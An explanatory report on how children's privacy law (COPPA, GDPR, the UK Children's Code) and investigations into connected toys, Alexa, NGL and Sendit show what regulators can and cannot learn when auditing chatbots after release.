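# What Children's Privacy Enforcement Shows About Auditing Chatbots After Release

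## Children's privacy law and the problem of checking a chatbot after release

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations in text or speech. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps that play a friend or a fictional character, voice assistants, and toys that talk back. Children use all of them. In the United States and Britain, no regulator has to approve what such a product will say before a child can talk to it, so officials mostly learn after release how it treats children. Much of what they have learned about earlier products came through children's privacy law, which US regulators have enforced since 2000 against websites, then apps, then connected toys. That law governs children's data. It is poorly suited to finding out what a machine told a child, and much of the difficulty comes from how chatbots work.

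### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a ten-year-old opens a homework app and types "I'm 10 and everyone at school hates me." The app attaches an account number and a device identifier and sends the text to the company's server. (With a talking toy, speech-recognition software first turns the recorded sound into text.) The server then builds a longer document. It begins with the company's standing instructions, which the child never sees and which set out the chatbot's purpose, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. Any notes kept from earlier sessions come next, followed by the recent turns of the conversation and then the new message.

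Many app companies' servers send the whole document to a language model run by an outside supplier such as OpenAI or Google. The model generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each at random from a weighted list of likely candidates. A filter, often a smaller model that scores text for sexual content, self-harm and the like, checks the reply and sometimes the child's message. If the score passes a threshold, the child gets a stock message instead of the reply. The company stores the exchange in a chat log, and the supplier may keep its own copy for a while.

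A chatbot's deployed configuration consists of its model version, standing instructions, filter, memory and account settings at a given moment, and any of these can change while the app looks the same. The supplier can replace the model without changing its name. An engineer can add a sentence to the standing instructions at any time. Companies run experiments that give half their users one version and half another, so two children in the same classroom may be talking to different versions. A three-month-old account has stored notes that a new one lacks. Even if none of this changes, the chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later because each answer involves a random draw.

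Rare behaviour is therefore hard to catch. If a configuration produces a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 1,000, an investigator who holds 300 conversations has about a 74 percent chance of seeing none (0.999^300), and would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If children hold 100,000 conversations a day with the product, about 100 a day will include a dangerous reply while the investigation continues.

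### What US law requires

The main American statute is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. Congress left the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, whose COPPA Rule took effect in April 2000. The Rule covers commercial services directed to children under 13, and general-audience commercial services whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Rule's current text, the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, lists the factors the FTC weighs in deciding whether a service is directed to children, including its subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising, marketing plans, user reviews, and evidence about who uses it. Smart toys can also fall under the Rule, according to the FTC staff's question-and-answer guide, *Complying with COPPA*.

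A covered company must post a notice of what it collects and send parents a separate notice. With a few exceptions, it must also get verifiable parental consent before collecting anything, using a method reasonably designed to show that the permission comes from the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, and a photo ID that trained staff match to a picture of the parent's face. Parents can review what the company holds on their child and have it deleted.

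The ten-year-old's message counts as personal information once the company ties it to an identifier. If the homework app is directed to children, the company needed a parent's consent before collecting the message. If the child typed the same words into a general-audience chatbot, the consent requirement depends on whether the company had actual knowledge that the user was a child, and the Rule does not define "actual knowledge." The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, a business guide that shares the Rule's name, explains that an ad network can acquire this knowledge when a concerned parent tells one of its representatives. It is less clear whether a company has actual knowledge when a child types "I'm 10" and no employee ever opens the log.

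The FTC amended the Rule in 2025. The changes took effect on June 23, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them, according to the FTC's notice, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Voiceprints and other biometric identifiers now count as personal information. Companies need a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need a separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The supplier of an outside model does not count as a third party if it only helps to run the service. But the FTC took the view that disclosing children's information to third parties to train AI is not integral, in commentary quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025). So whether it is legal to send a child's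 message to the supplier can depend on what the supplier later does with it, which nobody can see by using the chatbot.

Some of these protections make investigations harder. A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. Deleting the recording protects the child's privacy, but it also means nobody can play back what the child said to the toy.

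Section 5 of the FTC Act, which applies alongside COPPA, bans deceptive and unfair practices and protects consumers of any age. The FTC (2025) sets out both tests in a memo on its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is "likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

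The FTC enforces both laws, usually with the Justice Department representing it when it seeks civil penalties, and state attorneys general can also sue under COPPA. The law firm Finnegan gives the maximum COPPA penalty as $53,088 per violation, and each child may count as a separate violation. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to resolve the Justice Department's COPPA claims, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

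### What British and European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU applies directly and Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, puts more weight on paperwork done in advance. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The company must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its safeguards. It must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. If the risk would stay high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts processing. Replacing one outside model with another could well change the risk, but the company is the first to decide whether it does, and it has no general duty to publish the assessment.

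Britain also has the Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the regulator, the ICO, to write it, and the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) lists connected toys among the services it covers. The Code is "not a new law", according to the foreword of the ICO's *Age appropriate design code*. It explains how the GDPR applies to children, and the ICO enforces the GDPR itself. The Code can also cover services that are not aimed at children. If children are likely to use such a service, the ICO expects the company either to meet the standards or to use age assurance (a method of establishing or estimating users' ages) that suits the risk.

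The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the single commissioner with a board, the Information Commission, as a government minister explained in a parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). In the EU, each country's data protection authority enforces the GDPR. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead.

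### From a tip to an order

An FTC case can begin with a parent's complaint, a researcher's report, an advocacy group's petition or a newspaper story, but the agency need not act on any of them. Staff generally keep investigations secret, so the public may hear nothing for a year or more. Their main tool is the civil investigative demand, which has legal force and can require existing documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order a company to give written answers under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even when the agency is only studying an industry.

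To bring charges, the Commission needs "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, a standard well short of proof. A company that contests the charges within the agency goes before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, then a court of appeals. Most companies settle. In the agency's process, a company can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability and give up its right to go to court; the FTC takes public comment for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final. When the government seeks COPPA penalties, the case goes to federal court, and a judge signs the settlement. Disney settled in federal court, agreeing to pay $10 million over allegations that it let others collect data from children watching its videos on YouTube, and a judge approved the order in December 2025, according to the FTC.

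Both sides have reasons to settle without an admission. An admission would give parents evidence for their own lawsuits, and a settlement gives the agency a binding order, with penalties for breaking it, without the risk of losing at trial. This makes the cases considerably weaker as evidence, because the public record usually consists of a complaint that no judge has tested and an order that the company accepted. The FTC's claims about the robot-toy maker Apitor, for instance, remain allegations. Such a complaint still deserves more weight than a press report, because FTC staff can draw on documents that the company had to hand over, but the company's side of the story is mostly missing.

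In Britain and Europe, the regulator issues a provisional notice, hears the company's answer, and then either drops the matter or publishes a final decision with findings, which the company can appeal. The British case over Snap's chatbot My AI got as far as the provisional notice.

### Two questions that privacy law tends to run together

Whether a company handled a child's data lawfully is a separate question from whether its product said or did something harmful to the child. A company that collects valid parental consent, encrypts everything and deletes it on schedule would comply with COPPA even if its chatbot advised a lonely ten-year-old to stop eating. Another company's chatbot might answer the same child kindly and sensibly, but passing the conversation to an advertiser without a parent's permission would clearly violate COPPA.

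Most privacy law lets a regulator ask only about data. The amended COPPA Rule requires companies to test their safeguards regularly and reassess them every year, but those safeguards protect the confidentiality, security and integrity of information. The rule does not require companies to test what their products say. The FTC came closer to regulating how products behave when it proposed limiting push notifications that draw children back to an app. It dropped the proposal from the final rule but said it remained concerned about techniques that keep children online in ways that could harm their mental health.

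Other laws are broader. A DPIA has to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, which can include a harmful reply built on a child's own data. Section 5 is broader still, since a company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children may be deceiving parents if it is not. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which undisclosed steering of a chatbot's answers toward goals that users don't expect would probably count as deception. The proposal responded to alleged political bias, as PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported, but the theory might also apply to a companion app whose maker has quietly tuned it to keep a child talking. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that what the agency calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the proposal identifies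 no deceived consumers. The constitutional objection is serious, but it would apply with less force to a false claim about safety than to a chatbot's opinions.

State attorneys general have already pursued harm directly. In *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, Parsons (2026) describes Meta's settlement with 52 of them over claims that it knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram. The House of Representatives passed a child-safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced its own bills, which cover chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators and thinks many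 of them copy measures that already failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

### What an audit after release has to establish

Whatever the legal basis, someone has to find out what the product did. In an audit after release, people who do not answer to the team that built the product examine the deployed configuration to establish how it handles data and behaves with users. Before release, the developer, or someone the developer pays, tests a candidate version on invented users and can fix problems before any child uses it. But these testers cannot test an account that has been in use for three months, or a sentence that an engineer adds to the configuration after release.

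To establish what happened to one child, an auditor needs the chat log and a record of the configuration that was live at the time. Estimating how often the same thing happens requires many conversations, real or staged. A regulator can demand logs that a company has kept, but COPPA does not require the company to keep old versions of the chatbot's standing instructions, and the law's deletion rules encourage companies to keep less data. Some regulators also have statutory power to audit companies directly.

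Regulators, researchers and families' lawyers have had to rely on whatever evidence they could get. They have taken toys apart and recorded the data the toys sent. They have obtained internal files through information demands and read companies' risk assessments of their own products. Disputes over age checks have revealed what companies knew about their users' ages, and reviews of many services at once have allowed comparisons between them. Investigators have opened test accounts, often posing as children, to see what a chatbot would say. Families have used stored chats as evidence in court. Some settlements also require the company to hire an independent assessor, an outside firm that reports on whether the company is keeping its promises.

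## Inspecting toys and their data traffic

Anyone can buy a toy, install its app and record what it sends over the internet. The maker doesn't have to agree or even know, so regulators, hobbyists, consumer groups and Senate staff have all done this work. It mostly yields evidence about where a child's data goes and whether the maker told parents.

### How an inspection works

Testers buy the toy in an ordinary shop, to get the same product a family would, and install its companion app on a phone. Every Android app contains a file listing the permissions it may request, such as access to the microphone or to precise location. The testers read that list and then search the app's code for software development kits (SDKs), ready-made packages that other companies supply for jobs like sending notifications or counting users. Exodus Privacy (2020), a tracker catalogue, lists two markers for the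 Chinese notification kit JPush, a particular name in the app's code and traffic to the servers of its developer, Jiguang. A match in the code shows only that the app includes the kit. The app may never run the part that collects location, so the testers also have to watch the traffic.

To inspect a toy's data traffic, testers connect the toy and the phone that runs its app to a Wi-Fi network they control and record everything that passes through it. Most of this traffic is encrypted. On a phone, testers can often get around the encryption by installing their own security certificate, which makes the app accept their computer as the company's server. The computer decrypts each message, keeps a copy, encrypts it again and sends it on. Some apps refuse unfamiliar certificates, and a toy with no settings menu may offer no way to install one.

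Testers can see the destination, size and timing of each transmission even when they can't read its contents. Ten seconds of speech compressed at 16 kilobits per second takes up about 20 kilobytes, while the same words as text would take up perhaps 150 bytes. A 20-kilobyte upload just after a child speaks therefore suggests that the toy sent the recording itself.

JPush shows how much effort inspecting an app's data traffic can take. The privacy-testing firm AppCensus and its partners tracked the kit for nine months and published results for 31 Android apps in September 2020. Many of the apps sent precise locations and permanent device identifiers to Jiguang, also called Aurora Mobile, according to AppCensus' *Aurora Mobile's JPush SDK*. Several sent location data when nobody was using them, after the testers had only installed the app, restarted the phone and unlocked the screen. Jiguang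 had also scrambled the kit's code, which makes it harder to inspect, and some versions used home-made encryption. The testers could still read those messages because each one contained its own decryption key, but better encryption might well have stopped them.

Testers may also test the service behind the toy for security holes, for instance by logging in as one parent and changing a number in a request to see whether the server returns another child's profile. This needs restraint, because finding a hole exposes real children's data to the testers, and accessing a company's server without permission can be a crime.

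The last step is to compare the results with the privacy policy, preferably with several dated copies, because policies change. In a letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), senators asked one AI toy maker why its policy no longer named OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that collect or maintain children's information. Such a change could mean that the toy stopped using those suppliers, or only that the policy's wording changed.

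### Apitor

Apitor Technology, a company in Shenzhen, has sold programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14 since at least 2022, promoting them as a way to learn coding. The robots were available to U.S. buyers on Amazon, and a child needs Apitor's free app to make one move. The government sued Apitor in federal court in California on September 2, 2025, after the FTC voted 3-0 to refer the matter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) reads much like a tester's notes.

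The app required Android users to turn on location permission before they could connect to the robot. Once a user agreed, the app began collecting the device's precise location in the background and sending it to JPush's servers. According to the complaint, it did this without notifying parents or asking for their consent, whether the child had registered an account or was using the app as a guest.

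The permission request alone would not have proved much. Apitor's app found the robot over Bluetooth, and for several years Android required apps to have location permission before they could search for nearby Bluetooth devices. A toy app that never misused location data could have shown the same message. The traffic was stronger evidence, because the robot did not need to send a child's location to a notification company to work.

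The government also compared Apitor's privacy policy with Jiguang's. In its policy, Apitor declared "We care about children's privacy" and promised to comply with COPPA, but did not mention that another company could collect children's locations. Jiguang stated in the policy on its public website that its kits collect location when users enable the permission. The policy also allowed Jiguang to use the data for advertising and to share it. The FTC advised other companies to learn how the outside code in their products works and to check its supplier's policy against their own.

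The complaint does not explain how the case began or what files, if any, Apitor handed over, but an outsider with a phone and a robot could check nearly all of its allegations about the app. To support the claim that Apitor knew it was breaking the rules, the government cited the company's own privacy policy, which showed that Apitor knew about COPPA. The government therefore had little need for internal email, which other FTC cases may draw on. AppCensus had described JPush's background collection five years earlier, so a regulator could have searched the app stores for children's apps containing the kit at any time since. That study covered other apps, so a regulator who found JPush in a new one would still have needed to test its traffic.

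The complaint's evidence is weakest on the number of children. The complaint states in one place that Apitor collected the locations of "thousands of children" and in another that it "likely" did. It supports the figure with downloads, which numbered in the thousands on Google Play. Some of the app's users were probably 13 or 14, and some were parents. A more exact count would require the records on Jiguang's servers.

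Apitor settled, and a judge signed the order on September 29, 2025. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) requires Apitor to notify parents and get verifiable consent before it collects children's data, including through outside code. Apitor must also delete a child's data when a parent asks and keep data no longer than reasonably necessary. It had 60 days to delete the personal information of all Android app users and their parents, except where it had given notice and obtained consent, and to confirm this in a sworn statement.

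The penalty was $500,000, but the court suspended it because Apitor could not pay. The company owes the full amount if the court finds that it lied about its finances. Apitor neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it agreed that the FTC can treat them as true in any later civil suit the agency brings. The order also requires Apitor to file reports and keep records, and it lets officials pose as customers to check compliance.

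Jiguang was not a defendant. Apitor's sworn statement can account for the data Apitor holds, and a new inspection of the app would show whether it still sends locations, but not what happened to the locations Jiguang already had.

### Cayla, CloudPets and VTech

Regulators and researchers had been examining connected toys for about a decade by then, with mixed results.

My Friend Cayla, a doll from Genesis Toys, contained a microphone and linked by Bluetooth to an app. The app exchanged data with an outside speech-recognition company so that the doll could answer questions (Snopes, 2017). In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council published research concluding that Cayla and another toy, i-Que, failed basic standards of consumer rights, security and privacy. BEUC, the European federation that the council belongs to, described this research in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*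 (2017) and complained that the German ban left buyers with little prospect of compensation.

On February 17, 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), banned the doll, classing it as a concealed surveillance device. The agency's president explained that objects that hide a microphone and can transmit a signal unnoticed compromise people's privacy (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017). The legal test was what the doll could do, so an inspector could establish everything the test required by examining one doll. Nobody had to prove that a stranger had listened to a child. The agency told parents to destroy their dolls.

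EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had joined consumer organisations in a complaint to the FTC about the same doll. EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017) reported that the FTC had failed to act while American families kept buying it. As a complainant, EPIC was hardly neutral. The American law, COPPA, was also narrower, because it regulates how a company collects data and does not prohibit owning a doll that could transmit a child's voice.

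CloudPets were soft toys that let children and their parents exchange voice messages through an app. In late February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt described how easily an outsider could steal the company's customer records, including parents' email addresses, and listen to the recordings, such as one of a little girl telling her parents that she loved them. Fortune (2017) traced the weakness to a Romanian company that the app relied on, so a tester who only took the toy apart would have missed it.

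In November 2015 a journalist told VTech, which makes electronic learning toys, that a hacker had accessed its network and personal information about users of its Kid Connect app. The FTC investigated for two years and settled in 2018 for $650,000, in what it called its first children's privacy case involving internet-connected toys. It alleged that Kid Connect had collected the data of hundreds of thousands of children without proper notice or consent, and that VTech's security was inadequate. The law firm Wiley noted in *Electronic Toy Maker Settles with FTC* that VTech stressed it had admitted no violation.

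An ordinary buyer could probably have spotted the missing consent step while setting up the app, but the security failings were harder to see from outside. VTech's privacy policy promised that most personal information submitted through two of its services would be encrypted, which the FTC alleged was false, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Settlement Involving Connected Toys*. A traffic recording can show whether a toy encrypts data on its way to the company, but checking how the company then stores the data requires access to its servers.

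### Toys with a language model

The apps that come with the newer AI toys raise some of the old worries. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported a warning that these apps track users and may hold more permissions than they should. The most revealing discoveries of early 2026, though, came from the companies' servers.

Bondu makes a talking toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026, a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker pre-ordered two and asked whether they were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes how Thacker's friend Joel Margolis took up the search on January 10 and, about 30 minutes in, noticed an unfamiliar address in the security settings that Bondu's website sends to every browser. The address led to the company's administration panel, which accepted a login from any Google account.

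The panel gave the two researchers access to every transcript Bondu held of children's conversations with the toy. It also contained children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of their relatives, and the goals their parents had set for them. Anyone using the panel could restart a toy or update its built-in software. A separate flaw let the researchers retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number. Citing *Wired*, Senator Hassan (2026) wrote to Bondu's chief executive that more than 50,000 transcripts had been exposed.

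Margolis first emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 that afternoon, then found the chief executive on LinkedIn. Bondu took the panel offline at 6:54, ten minutes after Margolis sent a full report, and restored it the next day with authentication, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026). The company checked its access logs and found no unauthorized access apart from the researchers'. Hassan asked for the basis of that conclusion, since only Bondu had seen the logs.

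As far as Thacker could tell, Bondu's privacy policy disclosed the data that the toy collected. The company's security claims were less accurate. Its website promised that only authorised core team members who needed personal data could see it, but the whole team shared customer support, so everyone had access. Thacker also credited Bondu with deleting audio recordings automatically after a set period and preventing anyone from listening through the microphone or altering what the toy was saying in a live session.

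The Bondu panel held better evidence of how a chatbot behaves with children than an inspection could normally produce. It contained the conversations themselves, the notes on each child that the company fed into the model, and the names of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. By Thacker's account, the two researchers opened and stored only what they needed to prove the flaw. That was the right thing to do, so their work shows who could have read the transcripts but not whether the toy gave any child a harmful answer.

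Senate staff found the second exposure by a more conventional method, recording the network traffic of a Miko 3, a talking robot for children. The offices of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had questioned Miko, the company that sells it, in December 2025 and were not satisfied with the answers. The traffic led staff to a publicly accessible store of audio files that appeared to contain all of the robot's spoken replies since December. In their letter of February 11, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn, the senators estimated that these came from "thousands – if not tens of thousands" of conversations.

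The files held only the robot's side of the conversations, but they often contained children's names and details of what the children had talked about, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, a press release from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, reports that Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

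No regulator appears to have announced an enforcement action against the maker of an AI toy in 2025 or 2026. The Apitor case was not one, because the company's robots follow programs that children write and the case concerned location data. In March 2026 senators wrote to the FTC's chairman to support its study of AI companion products and urge the agency to use its full authority against toy sellers that deceive parents or treat them unfairly (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The FTC may already be investigating in secret. If a case over Bondu took as long as VTech's did, it would become public in early 2028.

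### What inspection can and cannot establish

These tests take little time or equipment. Margolis needed about half an hour and a Google account, and Senate staff needed one robot and a network recording. If testers keep the exact version of the app and the company disputes the result, another laboratory can repeat the test to see whether the app sends the same data to the same place. The company cannot prepare for the test or choose which documents to hand over. A regulator with a list of known SDKs could search thousands of apps for them and run the slower traffic tests only on those that match.

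A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem, because a recording covers only the hours when the testers were listening and what they did in that time. AppCensus caught some of JPush's background transmissions by restarting the phone and unlocking the screen, and testers who skipped those steps could have missed them. Apitor's app sent no location data until the user granted permission. Testers can try many such triggers, but only the ones they think of.

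AI toys are also hard to inspect because most of the relevant activity happens after the data leaves the toy. A recording may show a toy sending speech to its maker's server and getting speech back, but that traffic looks the same whether the maker passes the child's words to one outside model or three, and whether the supplier deletes them or keeps them for training. The senators had a robot and a recording of its traffic and still had to ask Miko which AI models it used, which other companies received the data, and how it deleted children's information from backups.

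The two senators also asked for the decrypted messages from a sample session with a real robot and the technical documents describing what the robots send back. This material would narrow the gap. Their letter does not compel an answer, but an FTC civil investigative demand could. It could also cover the messages between Miko and its model suppliers, which inspecting a toy cannot capture.

A traffic recording also cannot show why a toy said something. If a robot tells a child not to go to bed yet, the recording may contain that sentence, and perhaps the child's words just before it. The standing instructions, the stored notes about the child and the filter's score stay on the server, so testers cannot tell whether an engineer told the robot to prolong conversations or the model produced the sentence by chance. They can talk to the toy for longer and count how often it says such things, but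 that is a test of its conversation and has its own difficulties.

Changes over time are also harder to detect in an AI toy than they were in Apitor's. The code that sent children's locations to JPush was in the app, so anyone could download a new version and compare it with the old one. The replies of a toy like Bondu's depend on models and instructions held on servers, and outsiders can't get the old and new versions to compare them. The testers could repeat their inspection every month, find the same app sending the same kind of data to the same address, and not know that the toy had begun to answer differently.

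## Company records obtained in investigations: Alexa, NGL and Sendit

A change on a company's servers may not show up in a toy's data traffic, but it often shows up in the company's own records, such as bug reports, group chats and dated database entries. The FTC can demand these records. In the cases against Amazon and the makers of two anonymous messaging apps, NGL and Sendit, the government used them to argue that the companies knew about a problem and carried on. None of these cases depended on what a chatbot told a child, but they show what a regulator can learn from a company's files and what it cannot.

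### Alexa's deleted recordings

Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, starts recording when it detects its wake word. It saves each request as an audio file and a written transcript. In May 2018 Amazon launched an Echo for children and a service that gave each child a profile with a name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had profiles, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), and by default Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts forever.

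Amazon told parents that they could delete their child's recordings at any time. When a parent pressed "delete recording", the play button and the written text disappeared from the screen. But until mid-2019, Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in other data stores and continued to use them to improve the product. A tester with an Echo, a phone and a traffic recorder would have seen the same thing as the parent, so proving this allegation required evidence from inside Amazon.

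COPPA protects both the recording and the transcript. An audio file containing a child's voice is personal information in itself, even if the child only asks for a joke. COPPA treats a transcript like a typed message, and Amazon linked its transcripts to the child's profile, so a parent's right to deletion covered the transcripts as well as the recordings. COPPA's exception for recordings that a company deletes immediately did not cover those Amazon kept for years.

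Amazon said it kept children's voice recordings to respond to commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. The government answered that responding takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so their recordings were worth keeping as speech recognition training material that Amazon's adult customers could not supply.

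Amazon's records were most damaging on location data, which the Alexa app collected from users generally. In February 2018, Amazon discovered that it was keeping locations users had asked it to delete. It considered the problem fixed in October 2018, found in April 2019 that it wasn't, and took corrective action that September. It found more deletion errors that same month, twice in 2020, and again in 2021 and early 2022. An outsider who got into the servers could have found the leftover data, but could not have learned from it that Amazon had known about the problem for years. The government also alleged that 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings for about a year, and that roughly half had no business need for it.

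In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first civil investigative demand, Amazon introduced a setting that deletes recordings automatically after three or 18 months. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the demand prompted the change. By default, Amazon still kept recordings indefinitely. The government sued in May 2023, nearly four years after the demand, and Amazon settled for $25 million, or about $31 per child's profile, without admitting or denying the allegations. The Department of Justice announced that the court had entered the settlement order.

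### NGL and its "world class" filter

NGL, short for "not gonna lie", lets users post a link on social media and collect anonymous replies. Fewer than 1,000 people downloaded it in the six months after its launch in December 2021. Its founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo, then had the app send users its own messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", which looked as if friends had written them. Millions of people downloaded the app in June and July 2022. A button under each message offered to reveal the sender for a subscription of up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers got hints, such as the type of phone the sender used, and some were false.

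The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney sued NGL in July 2024. Much of the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) consists of staff messages. In one, Figueiredo wrote that many of the harassment complaints seemed to come from the company's own fake questions, and ended with "lol". When an employee asked in July 2022 why the company was still sending the fake questions, Vir told the team to continue but to add a small line of text attributing them to "team NGL". Figueiredo preferred to make it "way harder to find out we sent them". Another manager's response to a customer who felt cheated by the subscription was "Lol suckers".

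Journalists had already tested the app that same month and found that the messages were fake. The staff messages added evidence that the founders knew users were upset and discussed how to hide the source. This matters legally because the government can seek civil penalties for a rule violation only if the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The staff messages also helped the FTC sue the two founders personally.

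NGL also told parents that it used "world class AI content moderation", including deep learning, to "filter out harmful language and bullying". The FTC called this claim false. One news outlet's test found that the filter let through "You're fat" and "Everyone hates you", and another outlet found that it did not block threatening messages with knife emojis. An assistant principal in New York complained in early 2023 that students were using the app to send threats and sexually explicit content. According to the FTC, the founders reviewed several of the press reports and kept making the claim.

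The complaint gives no figure for how often NGL's filter worked, so if the company ever measured this, the government did not cite the result. The company's files showed that the founders had been warned, but the evidence that the filter failed came from reporters and users.

### Why a false claim is easier to prove than a harmful reply

The FTC could challenge NGL's safety claim without that figure because a deception case starts with the company's own words. NGL made the claim on a public website, where anyone could save a copy. The agency had to show that the claim was misleading and material, and parents plainly care whether an app protects children from bullying. The FTC did not have to prove that a particular message had injured a particular child.

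A case over the harm itself requires much more evidence, because the unfairness test depends on injury to users. NGL received a complaint that a user's friend had attempted suicide because of the app, but other people wrote the cruel messages, so a court would have to separate the app's contribution from theirs. With a chatbot, an investigator would also need the log and configuration behind the reply. The FTC's unfairness claim against NGL instead targeted the marketing of anonymous messaging to children and teenagers, citing articles the founders had shared about the harm done by earlier apps of this kind.

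Advertisers must also have proof of a factual claim before they make it. In guidance on the NGL case, the FTC (2024) told businesses that this requirement applies to claims about AI, which aren't "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague to test. An investigator can therefore ask a company for the tests behind its safety claim. If the company never ran any, that counts against it, whereas in most other investigations missing data protects the company.

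Specific claims are easier for a regulator to disprove. One authentic transcript is enough to disprove an advertisement that a chatbot never discusses suicide with children, while a thousand bad transcripts might not disprove a company's claim that it "takes safety seriously". NGL's description of its filter as "world class" falls somewhere in between, and because NGL settled, no judge decided how many insults a filter can miss and still fit that description. Companies can also avoid making false claims by promising less, so deception law works best against companies that promise a lot.

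The settlement came to $5 million, of which $4.5 million was for refunds and $500,000 went to the district attorney's office. Customers had until April 6, 2026 to claim refunds, according to the FTC. The settlement also permanently bans NGL and its founders from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. NGL must ask users' ages without hinting which answer will let them in, and turn away minors. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, pointed out that COPPA does not require an age gate. Because of the ban, the FTC did not have to decide how good the filter would need to be for teenagers to use the app safely.

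### Sendit

Sendit works in much the same way. The government sued its owner, Iconic Hearts, and the company's chief executive, Hunter Rice, on September 29, 2025. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) uses outside testing and company records for different purposes.

In a November 2023 test, a user posted a Sendit prompt privately, so that nobody else could see it, but still received replies, including "your smile is cute:))". The user then paid for a "Diamond Membership", which was supposed to provide hints about the senders. The user got the same hint for three different fake messages, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone.

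This proved that Sendit sent fake messages and made up the hints, but it could not show the scale. According to the government, Sendit sent about 279 million or more fake messages between early 2021 and at least late 2024, chosen from more than 175 texts that the company called "engagement posts". Some were sexual, including "would you ever be f[riends] w[ith] b[enefits]". The government alleged that the membership, at $8.99 or $9.99 a week, brought in tens of millions of dollars, and that the company did not make clear that the membership renewed automatically. Learning a real sender's name usually cost another $29.99.

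Sendit's data was also relevant to whether the company had actual knowledge that users were under 13. In 2022, more than 116,000 users entered a date of birth showing that they were. According to the government, Sendit collected names, phone numbers, locations and photos without telling parents or getting their consent. It had also received complaints from parents and children that mentioned the child's age. A birth date in a profile field is much harder for a company to deny knowing about than an "I'm 10" typed into a chat, because the company designed the field to collect it.

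Correspondence with Apple supplied evidence of intent. In February 2022, after many refund requests and complaints, Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store. Rice responded that the company would make sure real humans sent all the messages. The government alleges that this was false and that the fake messages continued, including for more than a year after the FTC told the company in July 2023 that it was under investigation. In June 2024 the company made what the government called minor changes to the wording of its purchase buttons.

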